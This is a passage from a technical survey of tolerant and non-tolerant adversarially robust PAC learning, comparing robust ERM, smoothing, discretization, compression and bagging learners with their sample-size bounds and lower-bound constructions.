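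In the tolerantly realizable setting, the learner runs robust ERM at the larger radius on every possible labelling of the n unlabelled points and keeps each hypothesis whose robust loss on its labelling is zero. This leaves at most about n^(v_V) hypotheses. One of them comes from the true labelling, and its expected loss on the grid is small if n is large enough. The learner therefore needs the labelled sample only to choose a good hypothesis from a finite list. It then rounds that hypothesis to the grid.

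The paper gives two different rates for the number of labelled examples. The theorem states a rate of order

(v_V log n + log(1/δ))/ε²,

but the proof ends with 1/ε instead of 1/ε² and an extra factor of d(log(1+1/γ) + log d) on the v_V term. A direct calculation supports the smaller part of each. The list is finite, so the extra factor is unnecessary. Because the list contains a hypothesis with loss at most ε/2, a standard Chernoff bound can separate it from every hypothesis with loss above ε using about (v_V log n + log(1/δ))/ε labelled examples.

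The number of calls to robust ERM is a bigger practical problem, since n unlabelled points have 2^n labellings. The learner could avoid trying most of these labellings by labelling one point at a time and dropping any partial labelling that no hypothesis fits robustly, which would take about 2n · n^(v_V) calls.

In the agnostic setting, the list could be much longer, so the learner prunes it. If two hypotheses agree wherever both are robust on the unlabelled sample, the learner keeps the one that is robust on more points. The kept hypothesis can differ from the discarded one on a share of inputs up to about twice the benchmark. Adding the discarded hypothesis's loss gives a guarantee of three times the benchmark plus ε.

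### A bound from online learning

Montasser, Shetty and Zhivotovskiy (2025), in *Beyond Worst-Case Online Classification*, obtained a tolerant bound in a different setting, online learning, where an adversary presents points one at a time and the learner predicts each label before seeing the correct one. They compare the learner's mistakes with those of the best hypothesis in H when every point may move by a small distance, which we can take to be γr.

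Their learner covers the whole domain with N balls of radius γr and treats every point as the centre of a nearby ball. The hypotheses in H can label the N centres in at most (eN/v)^v different ways. The learner predicts by majority vote among the labellings that have made no mistakes so far, so each mistake by the learner eliminates at least half of them. If some hypothesis is correct throughout the ball of radius γr around every point presented, its labelling always survives, and the learner makes at most v log₂(eN/v) mistakes.

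A limit on mistakes yields a compression scheme. The compressor looks for a point z that the current classifier mislabels and that lies within r of a training point x. Whenever it finds one, it gives z and the correct label to the online learner. The ball of radius γr around z lies inside V(x), so the limit on mistakes applies, and the process ends with a classifier that is robustly correct on the whole sample. The decompressor can repeat the process using only the examples that led to mistakes. Montasser and colleagues obtain a scheme whose size is of order v log(eN/v), and an agnostic version with a sample size proportional to 1/ε².

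This bound's weakness is that N depends on the whole domain. If the domain is a Euclidean ball of radius B, N can be as large as about (1+2B/(γr))^d. With B = 100r, γ = 0.1 and d = 10, ln N can be about 76, whereas 10 ln 11 is about 24. On an unbounded domain, N is infinite. The bound also depends on r, which the tolerant definition for metric spaces does not allow.

Online learners cannot avoid this dependence in general. For every metric space, Montasser and colleagues construct a class with a nearly matching lower bound. The construction relies mainly on thresholds, for which the adversary can always present the middle of the remaining range and so force about log₂ N mistakes. Independent random examples are not chosen to locate the boundary, so the bounds for RERM-and-Smooth and RERM-and-Discretize involve only the points in a single ball.

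### The bounds side by side

The table also includes TolRERM, a variant of robust ERM that Bhattacharjee and colleagues proposed for "regular" classes, in which every point lies in some ball whose points all get the same label. Their γ is a distance, and D is the largest diameter of a perturbation region. The sample size in each row is the main term divided by ε in the tolerantly realizable setting or by ε² in the agnostic setting, up to constants, further logarithmic factors and a term for δ.

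| Learner | Setting | Main term | What it calls | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPaS | realizable | v(1+1/γ)^(ζd) | ordinary learner | smoothed classifier |
| Tolerant compression | both | v·ζd·log(1+1/γ) | robust ERM at (1+γ)r, many times | smoothed vote of many hypotheses |
| RERM-and-Smooth | both | v(log v + d log(1+1/γ)) | robust ERM at (1+γ)r, once | one smoothed hypothesis |
| RERM-and-Discretize | both | v·d(log(1+1/γ) + log d) | robust ERM on grid points, once | one rounded hypothesis |
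| Compression from online learning | both | v log(eN/v) | search for mislabelled points | vote over labellings of a cover |
| TolRERM | agnostic, regular classes | v·d·log(dD/(εγδ)) | variant of robust ERM | hypothesis in H |

The main term for tolerant compression grows only logarithmically as γ shrinks. In ten dimensions, reducing γ from 0.1 to 0.001 multiplies this term by about 2.9, whereas it multiplies the sample size for TPaS by about 4 × 10^19. A user who worries that the choice of γ is arbitrary can therefore make it very small with tolerant compression, provided that robust ERM is available.

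That condition is demanding, because robust ERM has to minimize the worst-case error over entire balls. Even the grid version, which checks finitely many points, may have to consider about 6 trillion around each training example in ten dimensions with γ = 0.1. Exploiting the structure of H can make this easier. For a halfspace, the program only has to compare the training point's distance from the boundary with the radius.

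Some dependence on d remains in all the general bounds. Ashtiani and colleagues ask whether it can be removed when γ = 1, since a learner that receives the unlabelled test points in advance can achieve a comparable guarantee without it. Their proofs have to cover V(x) with balls the size of W(z), which takes roughly (1+1/γ)^d balls, or 2^d when γ = 1. Covering only U(x) would take roughly (1/γ)^d balls, or one when γ = 1. For sample size, the answer is yes for every γ, because the non-tolerant bound that Hanneke and Shaeiri reported in 2026 does not depend on d, and every non-tolerant learner is also a tolerant one.

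## Does tolerance let the learner stay within its hypothesis class?

RERM-and-Smooth and RERM-and-Discretize both find a hypothesis in H and then alter it. A proper learner would output the hypothesis unaltered and so keep the advantages of H, such as short descriptions or fast predictions. For some classes with v = 1, no proper learner can succeed, even with a gap between the radii. For many familiar classes, however, robust ERM at the larger radius is enough.

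### Proper learning without tolerance

Montasser and colleagues proved the impossibility result for the non-tolerant setting with their class of isolated errors. For each subset of n points, the class contains a separate hypothesis that makes one error near each point in the subset. The robust losses of this class can have an arbitrarily large VC dimension even though v = 1.

This breaks uniform convergence but does not rule out a proper learner. The hypothesis for the empty subset labels everything 0 and is robust on all n points, so a learner could always return it. Montasser and colleagues prevent this by taking 3m points and keeping only the hypotheses that are non-robust on exactly m of them. The data come from only 2m of the points, so the learner has to guess which m points never appear and return the hypothesis that is non-robust on those. For every proper learner with m examples,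 some such distribution gives a robust loss above 1/8 with probability at least 1/7, even though H contains a hypothesis with robust loss 0.

### Errors that are present at every radius

This construction can fail under tolerance. If the isolated errors lie at distances between r and (1+γ)r from the points, they count against the benchmark but not against the learner's output. Ashtiani and colleagues therefore built a class whose errors come arbitrarily close to the points.

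Fix r and the largest tolerance g that the construction should cover. Place n centres x₁, …, xₙ on the real line, more than 2(1+g)r apart, so that the balls of radius (1+γ)r around them do not overlap for any γ up to g. Assign a different prime number p to each subset Z of the centres. The hypothesis h_Z gives label 1 to the locations

x_j + r/p, x_j + r/p², x_j + r/p³, …

for every centre x_j in Z. It gives label 0 to everything else, including the centres themselves.

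For example, with r = 1 and a centre at 0, the hypothesis with prime 2 errs at 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and the hypothesis with prime 3 errs at 1/3, 1/9, 1/27 and so on. A power of one prime never equals a power of another, so each location gets label 1 from at most one hypothesis, and v = 1.

Now suppose the true label of every centre is 0. If x_j belongs to Z, the sequence approaches x_j, so every ball around x_j contains an error and the robust loss of h_Z at x_j is 1 at every positive radius. If x_j does not belong to Z, the nearest error is close to some other centre, and the robust loss at x_j is 0 at every radius up to (1+g)r. The slack ξ is therefore 0 for any distribution on the centres, and the tolerant requirement is the same as the non-tolerant one.

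For a single fixed r, one error per centre at a distance below r would also be enough. With the sequences, the same class also causes failure at smaller actual radii, so shrinking r does not help.

### Guessing half of the centres

Ashtiani and colleagues keep only the hypotheses for which Z contains exactly n/2 centres. They consider uniform distributions over n/2 of the centres, all with label 0. The hypothesis whose Z consists of the other n/2 centres has zero robust loss at the larger radius, so each of these distributions is tolerantly realizable. They appeal to standard arguments to show that n/4 examples are too few for a proper learner to find a good Z. The calculation below fills in that step.

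If n = 100, 50 centres carry the probability and the learner sees 25 examples. At best, these are 25 different centres, which the learner should keep out of Z. It cannot tell which 25 of the other 75 also carry probability, but it has to put 50 centres into Z. If the 50 centres that carry the probability were chosen at random, any 50 of the 75 unseen ones would include an average of 50 × 25/75 ≈ 16.7 that carry probability. The average robust loss is therefore 16.7/50, or one third. It is higher if examples repeat or if the learner puts a centre from the sample into Z.

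The same fraction results for every n divisible by 4. Since the average over all these distributions is at least 1/3, at least one of them gives an expected robust loss of 1/3 or more. A loss between 0 and 1 with that expectation exceeds 1/8 with probability at least

(1/3 − 1/8)/(1 − 1/8) = 5/21,

or about 24%. With n/4 examples, no proper learner can therefore guarantee ε = 1/8 and δ = 0.2.

### One class that defeats every sample size

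So far the class depends on n, and a learner with more than n/4 examples might succeed. The last step combines the classes for all n into a single class by placing them on separate stretches of the line.

The 2025 proof takes the union, which leaves a loophole. A hypothesis built for one stretch labels every point on the other stretches 0, so if the data lie on a different stretch, the learner can return that hypothesis and have zero robust loss.

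Montasser and colleagues closed the same loophole in 2019 by making each hypothesis mislabel the points on all stretches but its own. This fix also works for the prime sequences. Each hypothesis gives label 1 to all centres outside its own stretch, which makes it wrong there at every radius, and checking the possible pairs of locations shows that v is still 1. For any sample size m, every proper learner then fails on the stretch with n = 4m centres. Placing the line inside a higher-dimensional space extends the result to every dimension d.

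### Smoothing erases the sequences

The locations with label 1 form a countable set, which has zero volume, so they never affect a majority vote over a ball. Smoothing therefore turns every hypothesis in the class into the classifier that gives label 0 everywhere. This classifier has zero robust loss on all the distributions on which the proper learners failed.

The constant classifier that always predicts 0 is also at least as good as every hypothesis in H on any other distribution. No hypothesis in H gives label 1 to a whole ball, so each one incurs a robust loss on every example with label 1. The constant classifier does too, but it is always right on examples with label 0. An improper learner can therefore learn this class without data or tolerance.

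Proper learning fails here only because H lacks the constant classifier. Adding it would make the class properly learnable and raise v only to 2. The theorem therefore rules out a general guarantee for proper learners, but it gives little reason to expect them to fail on a class that someone might use in practice.

### Regular classes

Bhattacharjee and colleagues exclude isolated errors with a condition on the shape of the hypotheses. A class H is α-regular if, for every h in H and every point x, there is a closed ball of radius α that contains x and on which h assigns the label h(x) to every point. The ball need not be centred at x. A class is regular if it is α-regular for some α > 0.

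Halfspaces are α-regular for every α, because a ball of any size fits on either side of a flat boundary and can touch it at any point. A hypothesis with a smooth curved boundary is also regular if the boundary does not bend too sharply or come too close to itself. More precisely, the hypothesis is α/2-regular if every point within distance α of the boundary has a unique nearest point on the boundary.

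The prime-sequence class is not regular for any α, since every ball around one of its errors also contains points with label 0. Axis-parallel boxes are not regular either, because no ball inside a box can contain one of its corners. Regularity is a serious restriction, since any boundary with a sharp kink fails in the same way, including those of many neural networks with piecewise-linear units.

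For regular classes, Bhattacharjee and colleagues proved a guarantee for TolRERM. Here γ is again a distance and not a ratio, and U^s(x) is the set of points within distance s of U(x). The algorithm has two steps:

1. Draw a radius s uniformly at random between εδγ/7 and γ.
2. Return a hypothesis in H with the smallest robust loss on the sample, letting the adversary use all of U^s(x).

The output belongs to H, so TolRERM is proper. It meets the tolerant requirement in the agnostic setting with a sample of order

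v·d·log(dD/(εγδ))/ε²,

where D is the largest diameter of any U(x). The sets U(x) can have any shape.

The proof replaces each infinite region with a finite set of test points. Let α = εδγ/7, and cover U^s(x) with balls of radius α/2. The test points are the centres of these balls that lie in U^s(x). Suppose h mislabels some point of U^(s−α)(x). By regularity, h is wrong throughout some ball of radius α/2 that contains this point. That ball lies inside U^s(x), and it must contain a test point, because its own centre is within α/2 of one. Hence

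loss on U^(s−α) ≤ loss on the test points ≤ loss on U^s.

There are at most about (D/α)^d test points per input, so uniform convergence holds for the middle loss.

The argument would still work with a somewhat smaller ball that is close to the mislabelled point but does not contain it. A right-angled corner has room for such a ball, so a weaker version of the condition could cover boxes that are not too thin. The proof also uses regularity at a scale set by γ. If a class is regular only at a smaller scale, the learner can run with a smaller γ, because a guarantee for a small tolerance implies one for a larger tolerance.

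### Is the random radius necessary?

Choosing the radius at random guards against jumps in the benchmark. The proof compares the best loss on the sample at s − α with the best loss at s, and these could differ greatly if a jump lay between the two radii. By the earlier lemma on random radii, the difference is at most ε/3 with probability at least 1 − δ/2.

A lemma by Raman and colleagues, which they call sandwich uniform convergence, makes this precaution unnecessary. If uniform convergence holds for some loss lying between a smaller loss and a larger one, then minimizing the larger loss on the sample gives a hypothesis whose expected smaller loss is at most ε above the best expected larger loss in H. The reasoning is the same as for RERM-and-Smooth in the agnostic setting.

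For a regular class, the learner can therefore train at the fixed radius γ. Covering the regions with balls of radius γ/2 gives a sample size of order

(v·d·log(D/γ) + log(1/δ))/ε²

when γ is small compared with D. This is slightly better than the original bound, because ε and δ no longer appear in the logarithm next to d.

The factor d·log(D/γ) is harder to remove for proper learners. We can replace each prime sequence with a single ball of radius γ inside U(x_j), again using different balls for different hypotheses. Every hypothesis is then γ-regular, and v is still 1. Up to a constant raised to the power d, (r/γ)^d such balls fit inside U(x_j), so the construction can have n of order d·log(r/γ). The counting argument applies unchanged, so a proper learner needs more than n/4 examples.

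### A finite set that catches every error

Raman and colleagues also give a more general condition. Suppose each V(x) contains a set of at most k test points such that every hypothesis that errs somewhere in U(x) also errs on at least one of them. Robust ERM on V then meets the tolerant requirement with a sample of order (v log k + log(1/δ))/ε². The learner does not need to be given the test points.

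Halfspaces in the plane show how the gap allows such a set. A regular polygon can be drawn around the disc of radius r so that each side touches the disc. A halfspace that labels all the corners correctly also labels everything between them correctly, including the disc. The corners can therefore serve as test points, provided they lie within the larger disc. With γ = 0.1 (as a ratio again), an octagon fits, so k = 8. With γ = 0.01, the polygon needs 23 corners, and with no gap, no finite number is enough.

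In the prime-sequence class, no two hypotheses share an error, so each test point can catch only one hypothesis. A centre on the stretch with n = 100 belongs to Z for about 5 × 10^28 hypotheses and needs a separate test point for each. The number of test points needed grows without limit as n grows, so the condition fails for the class as a whole.

RERM-and-Smooth can use η-nets that miss small errors because its vote removes those errors. A proper learner takes no such vote, so its test points have to detect every error.

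Without any extra condition on H, robust ERM still has a guarantee, though a weaker one. Raman and colleagues show that for every class of finite VC dimension, the probability that the returned hypothesis mislabels more than a fraction ρ of the ball is at most the robust benchmark plus ε. The required sample size grows roughly as v/(ρ²ε²). Their sandwich lemma also works with η-nets as the test points, which would reduce the factor 1/ρ² to about log(v/ρ).

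### When do halfspaces need tolerance?

If the perturbation regions are ordinary balls, robust ERM can learn halfspaces without tolerance. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Cullina and colleagues that about d/ε² examples are enough, up to logarithmic factors. In the octagon example, tolerance makes the proof simple, but another proof works without it.

If the perturbation regions can have any shape, however, the learner cannot always stay within its hypothesis class. Bhattacharjee and colleagues consider halfspaces whose boundaries pass within a distance W of the origin. In two or more dimensions, they construct regions for which no proper learner succeeds, even though some halfspace has zero robust loss.

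The construction starts with a sphere of radius slightly greater than W. Every boundary cuts this sphere, so every halfspace gives label 1 to at least a small cap. The sphere is divided into pieces, one for each group of m of the 3m inputs, and U(x) is the union of all pieces whose group includes x. All inputs have label 0. The cap of any halfspace the learner picks touches some piece, so the halfspace fails on the m inputs in that piece's group. But each piece is large enough to contain the cap of some halfspace, which then fails on only those m inputs. The learner again has to guess which m inputs to fail on.

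As m grows, the pieces become smaller, and the sphere has to shrink towards radius W so that the caps still fit. With a fixed tolerance, the enlarged regions extend at least γ beyond every boundary, so the caps cannot become arbitrarily small and only a limited number fit side by side. TolRERM learns these halfspaces for any regions of bounded diameter, with a sample of order d²·log(dD/(εγδ))/ε².

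### How close is "almost proper"?

Ashtiani and colleagues call their 2025 learners "almost proper" and describe RERM-and-Discretize as "γ-close to being proper", but they don't define either phrase precisely. The idea is that the final step shifts the decision boundary of a hypothesis ĥ in H only slightly.

The outputs of rounding and smoothing both agree with ĥ except within γr of its decision boundary. Rounding gives z the label of a grid point within γr, so its output can differ from ĥ(z) only if ĥ gives both labels within that distance. The same is true of smoothing, because the vote can overturn ĥ(z) only if at least half of W(z) has the other label.

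RERM-and-Smooth is fully proper for halfspaces, because a vote over a symmetric ball leaves a halfspace unchanged. Rounding turns the flat boundary into a staircase, but the rounded classifiers still form a class of VC dimension at most v, because if they can label a set of points in every possible way, H can do the same with the nearest grid points. Both outputs are closer to a member of H than the vote over hundreds of hypotheses that the 2023 compression learner may produce.

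For other classes, the phrase can be an overstatement. Suppose ĥ divides some part of the space into alternating stripes, much narrower than γr, with label 1 on 49% of the volume. Smoothing labels that whole part 0, so the output disagrees with ĥ on almost half of it.

ĥ and its smoothed version can agree at nearly every point and still have very different robust losses. In the prime-sequence class, they differ at only countably many points, but with n/4 examples the expected robust loss of ĥ can be at least one third, while the smoothed version's is 0. A developer who deployed ĥ itself because the learner was almost proper would therefore lose the guarantee.

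## Is tolerance needed for robust learning in general?

If two preprints from 2026 are correct, robust learning does not need tolerance to keep the sample size small. In August, Montasser proved that about v/ε examples are enough in the realizable setting with no gap between the radii. In September, Hanneke and Shaeiri published an independent proof of this bound and added a bound of about v/ε² for the agnostic setting. The best earlier bound without tolerance could be exponential in v, which was the main technical reason for introducing a gap. Learners that rely on smoothing still need the gap.

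### Why the earlier bound could be exponential

In 2019, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro built an improper learner for every class of finite VC dimension. It boosts robust ERM into a majority vote that is correct at every perturbation of every training example, then compresses this vote into a small set of training examples. The size of that set determines how many examples the learner needs.

The size depends on how many hypotheses have to vote. Suppose a vote among thousands of hypotheses is correct by a clear margin at every perturbation. A random selection of N of them will probably give the same result at any one point, but it has to do so at infinitely many points at once. This is uniform convergence with the roles of points and hypotheses exchanged, so the required N depends on the dual VC dimension v*, the largest number of hypotheses in H that can produce every combination of labels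 as the point x varies. An N of order v* is enough.

For thresholds on the line, v* = 1. Given two thresholds s < t, only three of the four combinations of above and below are possible, because no point is both below s and above t. For halfspaces in ten dimensions, v* = 10 and v = 11. Ten flat boundaries can cut the space into 2^10 regions, one for each combination of sides, but eleven boundaries cannot produce 2^11. In general, v* is at most 2^(v+1) − 1, and some classes reach this limit.

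Each voting hypothesis takes about v training examples to describe, so the 2019 sample size is of order v·v*/ε, up to logarithmic factors. For v = 10, v·v* can reach 20,470, but for the halfspaces it is only 110. The exponential bound was therefore a problem only for some classes. The number of calls to robust ERM was a more general problem because it grew like m^v for m training examples, which is 10^30 when m = 1,000 and v = 10.

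In 2022, the same three researchers found a learner whose sample size is optimal for each pair of a class and a perturbation type. They also found a dimension that characterizes which pairs are learnable. A finite v is sufficient but not necessary for learnability. For example, if U(x) is the whole space, every non-constant hypothesis has a robust loss of 1 on every example, so the learner only has to choose between two constant classifiers, even if v is infinite. Ashtiani and colleagues point out that the new dimension is defined through a graph that may have infinitely many vertices and edges. The 2022 paper includes a conjecture that v bounds this dimension up to a constant factor, and Montasser reports that his theorem proves it.

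### Bagging robust ERMs

Bagging, short for bootstrap aggregation, is a method that Leo Breiman introduced in 1996. It trains the same learner on many random resamples of the data and takes a majority vote. In Montasser's version, the learner is robust ERM at the actual radius r:

1. Choose a random number t between m/4 and m − 1.
2. Draw t examples, with replacement, from the first t training examples.
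3. Run robust ERM on them to get a hypothesis in H.
4. Repeat these steps N times, with N of order v* + log(1/δ), and output the majority vote of the N hypotheses.

In the realizable setting, the robust loss of this vote is of order (v + log(1/δ))/m with probability at least 1 − δ.

Smoothing and bagging both remove errors by voting. A smoothed classifier takes the votes of one hypothesis at many points around z, while a bagged classifier takes the votes of many hypotheses at z itself. Smoothing needs a gap because its votes can come from outside the ball where the training data constrain the hypothesis. Bagging uses no votes from outside that ball, and it does not require a measure of distance.

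The two-point example, where only the threshold at 0 is robust, shows the difference. Suppose a sample contains each point ten times, and each voter trains on a random subset that includes each example independently with probability 1/2. The probability that a subset contains no copy of one of the two points is about 0.2%. Robust ERM returns the threshold at 0 on all other subsets, so about 99.8% of the votes are correct at every point the adversary can reach.

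### Why the vote withstands the adversary

A single robust ERM can fail because the adversary chooses z after seeing which hypothesis the learner picked. If the adversary instead had to fix in advance a rule φ that replaces each x with a point φ(x) in U(x), the learner would face an ordinary learning problem. The functions x ↦ h(φ(x)) form a class of VC dimension at most v, and robust ERM makes no errors on the training points φ(x) because it is correct throughout U(x) for every training example x. Its average error on new points φ(x) is therefore of order v/m, up to a logarithmic factor.

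An adversary facing a vote over many independent training samples is effectively in this position. The best attack on such a vote is the z that the largest share of the hypotheses mislabel, and this z does not depend on any one sample. It therefore defines a fixed rule φ. Writing ĥ_S for the output of robust ERM on a sample S, the argument shows that

the average over (x, y) of max over z in U(x) of P_S(ĥ_S(z) ≠ y)

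is small. The average robust loss of a single ĥ_S has the maximum inside the probability over S, and it need not be small. The vote is wrong at some z only if at least half of the hypotheses mislabel it, so by Markov's inequality the robust loss of the vote is at most twice the displayed average. Montasser bounds the average square of the error share to remove the logarithmic factor.

The learner has only one sample, so it draws resamples from it instead of fresh samples. To analyse these, Montasser takes n examples and leaves out one at a time. A resample of n − 1 draws from all n examples misses a given example with probability at least 1/e, or about 37%. Any resample that includes the example yields a hypothesis that is robustly correct on it, so all the wrong votes come from resamples that miss it. The share of wrong votes among those resamples is at most e times the share among all resamples,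 which the previous argument bounds. The vote trained without an example therefore fails on that example in only about v of the n cases. A new test example is statistically no different from one left out, so the expected robust loss is of order v/n.

### A proof by counting subsets

Hanneke and Shaeiri use a variant they call binomial bagging, which trains a robust ERM on every subset of the sample and gives each of the 2^m resulting hypotheses one vote. Their proof for the realizable setting is short enough to give almost in full.

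We leave out each example in turn and train a vote on the others. Let q be the number of examples on which the vote trained without them makes a robust error. For each of these q examples, we fix one perturbation z_i that that example's vote mislabels.

1. At least half of the subsets that omit example i produce a hypothesis that is wrong at z_i. These make up at least a quarter of all subsets, so the average hypothesis is wrong at q/4 or more of the points z_i. It follows that at least 1/16 of all subsets produce a hypothesis that is wrong at q/5 or more of them.
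2. The hypotheses in H can produce only M different patterns of errors on the q points, where M ≤ (eq/v)^v if q ≥ v. Some single pattern with at least q/5 errors must therefore come from at least 2^m/(16M) subsets.
3. A subset that contains example i cannot produce an error at z_i, because robust ERM is correct throughout U(x_i). All the subsets in step 2 therefore omit the same q/5 or more examples, and at most 2^(m − q/5) subsets do so.

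Comparing the two counts gives 2^(q/5) ≤ 16M. The left side grows exponentially in q and the right side only polynomially, so q is bounded, and solving the inequality gives q ≤ 60v.

The expected robust loss of a vote trained on m − 1 examples is therefore at most 60v/m. For halfspaces in ten dimensions, about 13,200 examples reduce this bound to 0.05. The figure includes all constants and holds for every perturbation type, but it bounds only the expected loss. To get a high-probability guarantee, Hanneke and Shaeiri train one vote on each of many initial segments of the sample and combine these votes by majority.

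Both papers are recent preprints developed with help from AI models. Montasser used ChatGPT and Codex on several ideas and proofs. Hanneke and Shaeiri say that their main technical ideas came from a long exchange with ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Pro and Fable 5. The realizable bound is well supported because two different arguments lead to it and a reader can check the counting proof by hand. The optimal agnostic bound depends on the September preprint alone, and its proof is longer.

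### The agnostic setting

When no hypothesis has zero robust loss, a plain majority vote gives too weak a guarantee. An example counts as a robust error once half of the votes at some perturbation are wrong, so Markov's inequality bounds the robust loss only by about twice the benchmark.

Hanneke and Shaeiri avoid this doubling by keeping the share of votes for label 1 as a score and learning the cut-off from data. They use about two thirds of the sample to build the score and most of the remaining third to choose the cut-off with the lowest robust loss. If, for example, 30% of the votes are wrong at the worst perturbation of an example, the cut-offs that misclassify it fill 30% of the interval from 0 to 1. The robust loss averaged over all cut-offs therefore equals the average worst-case share of wrong votes, so at least one cut-off has a robust loss no higher than that.

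With κ = (v + log(1/δ))/m, their guarantee is

L^U(output) ≤ L^U(H) + C(√(L^U(H)·κ) + κ)

for a universal constant C. The excess loss shrinks like 1/m when the benchmark is 0 and like 1/√m when it is not. If κ = 0.001 and C = 1, the excess is 0.001 for a benchmark of 0, about 0.004 for a benchmark of 0.01 and about 0.015 for a benchmark of 0.2.

Montasser obtains a slightly weaker agnostic result by finding the largest part of the sample that some hypothesis classifies robustly, then boosting the bagging learner on that part. This multiplies v by an extra factor of log² m.

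Hanneke and Shaeiri's bound has no such factor. No bound that holds for every perturbation type can improve on it by more than a constant factor, because U(x) may contain only x, which makes the problem ordinary PAC learning. They conclude that, in the worst case over distributions, robust learning needs no more examples than ordinary learning, up to a constant factor. They also cite a 2018 study in which robust learning needed more examples on particular distributions. The benchmark L^U(H) can also be much higher than L(H), and more data cannot lower it.

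### The dual dimension moves to the oracle calls

The dual VC dimension no longer affects the sample size, but it still affects the number of calls to robust ERM. Montasser proves that this dependence is unavoidable in general. For every v, he constructs classes with v* = 2^(v+1) − 1. On these classes, any learner that makes fewer than v* calls can have robust loss above 1/5 with probability at least 1/3, however many examples it has.

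The case v = 1 shows how. Here v* = 3, so suppose the learner makes two calls and receives hypotheses f₁ and f₂. The construction guarantees that there are two points, a and b, such that

- f₁ gives label 0 to both points,
- f₂ gives label 1 to both points,
- every other hypothesis, including the robust one, gives 1 to a and 0 to b.

The learner cannot tell from f₁ and f₂ which point is a and which is b. The adversary presents a when the true label is 1 and b when it is 0, so the learner is wrong about half the time whatever it outputs. With a third hypothesis, even if it were not the robust one, the learner could take a majority vote of the three, which is correct at both points.

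For ordinary PAC learning, by contrast, Montasser cites work from 2024 and 2026 showing that a majority vote of just three ERMs achieves the optimal sample size for every class. However, his lower bound uses specially constructed perturbation sets, so it does not show that v* calls are needed when the perturbation sets are balls.

### What remains of the case for tolerance

Montasser notes in his preprint that his bound removes the dimension d and the parameter γ from the best tolerant bound in the realizable setting. Hanneke and Shaeiri write in theirs that the tolerant learners exploit a gap, which their own results do not need.

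The new bounds also hold in the tolerant setting because every non-tolerant learner is also a tolerant one. In the agnostic setting, they give a stronger guarantee because they compare the output with L^U(H) without the slack ξ. For general classes, the best known sample size with tolerance is therefore no longer smaller than the best known without it.

A better tolerant learner could not improve the worst-case rate either. If v points are so far apart that their balls of radius (1+γ)r do not overlap, and H contains one hypothesis for every way of labelling whole balls, then the robust loss at either radius equals the ordinary loss for data on these points. The classical lower bounds therefore apply with or without a gap. Tolerance may still reduce the number of examples needed for particular classes.

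The negative result for perturb-and-smooth still holds, because it concerns learners that receive only randomly perturbed points. Such learners fail without a gap even if they combine several classifiers. Bagging succeeds because robust ERM receives the original points and checks every perturbation of them.

### The open question at γ = 1

Ashtiani and colleagues left open whether a tolerant learner's sample size can be independent of d when γ = 1. The question goes back to a 2021 result by Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro on transductive learning, where the learner receives the unlabelled test points in advance and only has to label those. That result corresponds to γ = 1, and its sample size does not depend on d.

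The doubled radius arises as follows. Suppose the adversary has moved each test point x to some z within distance r, and the learner receives only z. The learner picks a hypothesis in H that fits the training labels and is constant on the ball of radius r around every z.

- If some hypothesis is correct within 2r of every original point, it qualifies, because the ball of radius r around z lies inside the ball of radius 2r around x.
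- Any hypothesis that qualifies gives z and x the same label, because x is within r of z.

The errors on the perturbed test points are therefore exactly the errors on the original ones, and ordinary VC theory gives a bound on those that does not involve d. The learner only has to protect the points the adversary presents, but it has to choose a new hypothesis for each new batch of test points.

The 2026 bounds show that ordinary, inductive learners, which must output a classifier before seeing any test points, can also avoid dependence on d. Ashtiani and colleagues also wondered whether their techniques could do this. An example not in any of these papers suggests that RERM-and-Smooth, which smooths the output of a single robust ERM, cannot.

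In a high dimension d, two balls of radius r with centres r apart share at most a fraction 0.87^d of their volume. For d ≥ 15, about 1.1^d points fit at distance r from x such that more than half of the ball of radius r around each point lies outside all the other balls. In the class on which proper learners failed, each hypothesis errs near half of n centres. We can replace every isolated error in that class with one of these unshared regions. No two hypotheses give label 1 to the same location, so v is still 1, but each error now fills most of a smoothing ball, so the vote does not remove it.

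The class has fewer than 2^n hypotheses, and each needs its own region near a centre, so n can be about d/7. By the earlier counting argument, n/4 examples, or about d/30, are too few for RERM-and-Smooth. Bagging learns the same class from a number of examples that does not depend on d. It also needs few calls, because v* = 1.

### What each kind of learner requires

| Learner | Gap | Training | What it must know | Work per prediction |
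|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPaS | yes | one call to an ordinary learner | r, γ and how to sample from balls | one hypothesis at many random points |
| RERM-and-Smooth | yes | one call to robust ERM | r, γ and how to sample from balls | one hypothesis at many random points |
| RERM-and-Discretize | yes | one call to robust ERM on grid points | r, γ and a grid | one hypothesis at one grid point |
| Bagging (Montasser) | no | order v* + log(1/δ) calls to robust ERM | U, but only through robust ERM | order v* + log(1/δ) hypotheses at one point |
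| Sampled binomial bagging (Hanneke and Shaeiri) | no | order v* + log(m/δ) calls for each of about 3m/4 initial segments | U, but only through robust ERM | all the resulting hypotheses at one point |

The bagging rows describe the realizable setting. Exact binomial bagging would need 2^m calls, so the table gives the version that samples subsets. Montasser's learner needs far fewer calls because it picks a random initial segment for each vote instead of treating every segment separately. Both methods can make their calls in parallel, which the 2019 boosting method could not do.

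Bagging works for any perturbation that robust ERM can handle, such as rotations or fog, while the smoothing learners need perturbation sets that are balls or similar sets. Robust ERM still requires knowing the perturbation type. Montasser also considers a learner that does not know U but can query an attack oracle for a perturbation that fools a given classifier. His theorem reduces the number of queries from exponential to polynomial in v and v*, multiplied by the Littlestone dimension. That dimension is infinite even for thresholds, so the result covers far fewer classes.

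Bagging has an advantage over a sampled smoothing vote at prediction time. With high probability, its N hypotheses approximate the full vote at every point at once, so knowing them doesn't help an adversary. A sampled smoothing vote needs fresh draws for each input.

The bagged vote is usually not in H, but for some classes the learner can replace it with a single hypothesis from H. Hanneke and Shaeiri use the projection number, which is the smallest k ≥ 2 that meets the following condition. For any finite list of hypotheses in H, some member of H predicts the list's majority label at every point where fewer than 1/k of the listed hypotheses disagree with that label. For thresholds k = 2, because the median threshold gives the majority label. Any class with a finite projection number k has a proper, non-tolerant learner in the realizable setting, with a sample size of order (k·v·log k + log(1/δ))/ε.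 The class of isolated errors has no finite projection number, since no proper learner can succeed on it.

All the non-tolerant learners in the table rely on robust ERM. Montasser notes that when robust ERM is efficient for a class, the robust learner is efficient too, provided v* is not too large. TPaS needs only an ordinary learner and random draws, and its sample size can be manageable in low dimensions. For someone who cannot run robust ERM, the gap still makes a guarantee possible with a single call to an ordinary learner.

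## What do these theorems say about smoothed classifiers used in practice?

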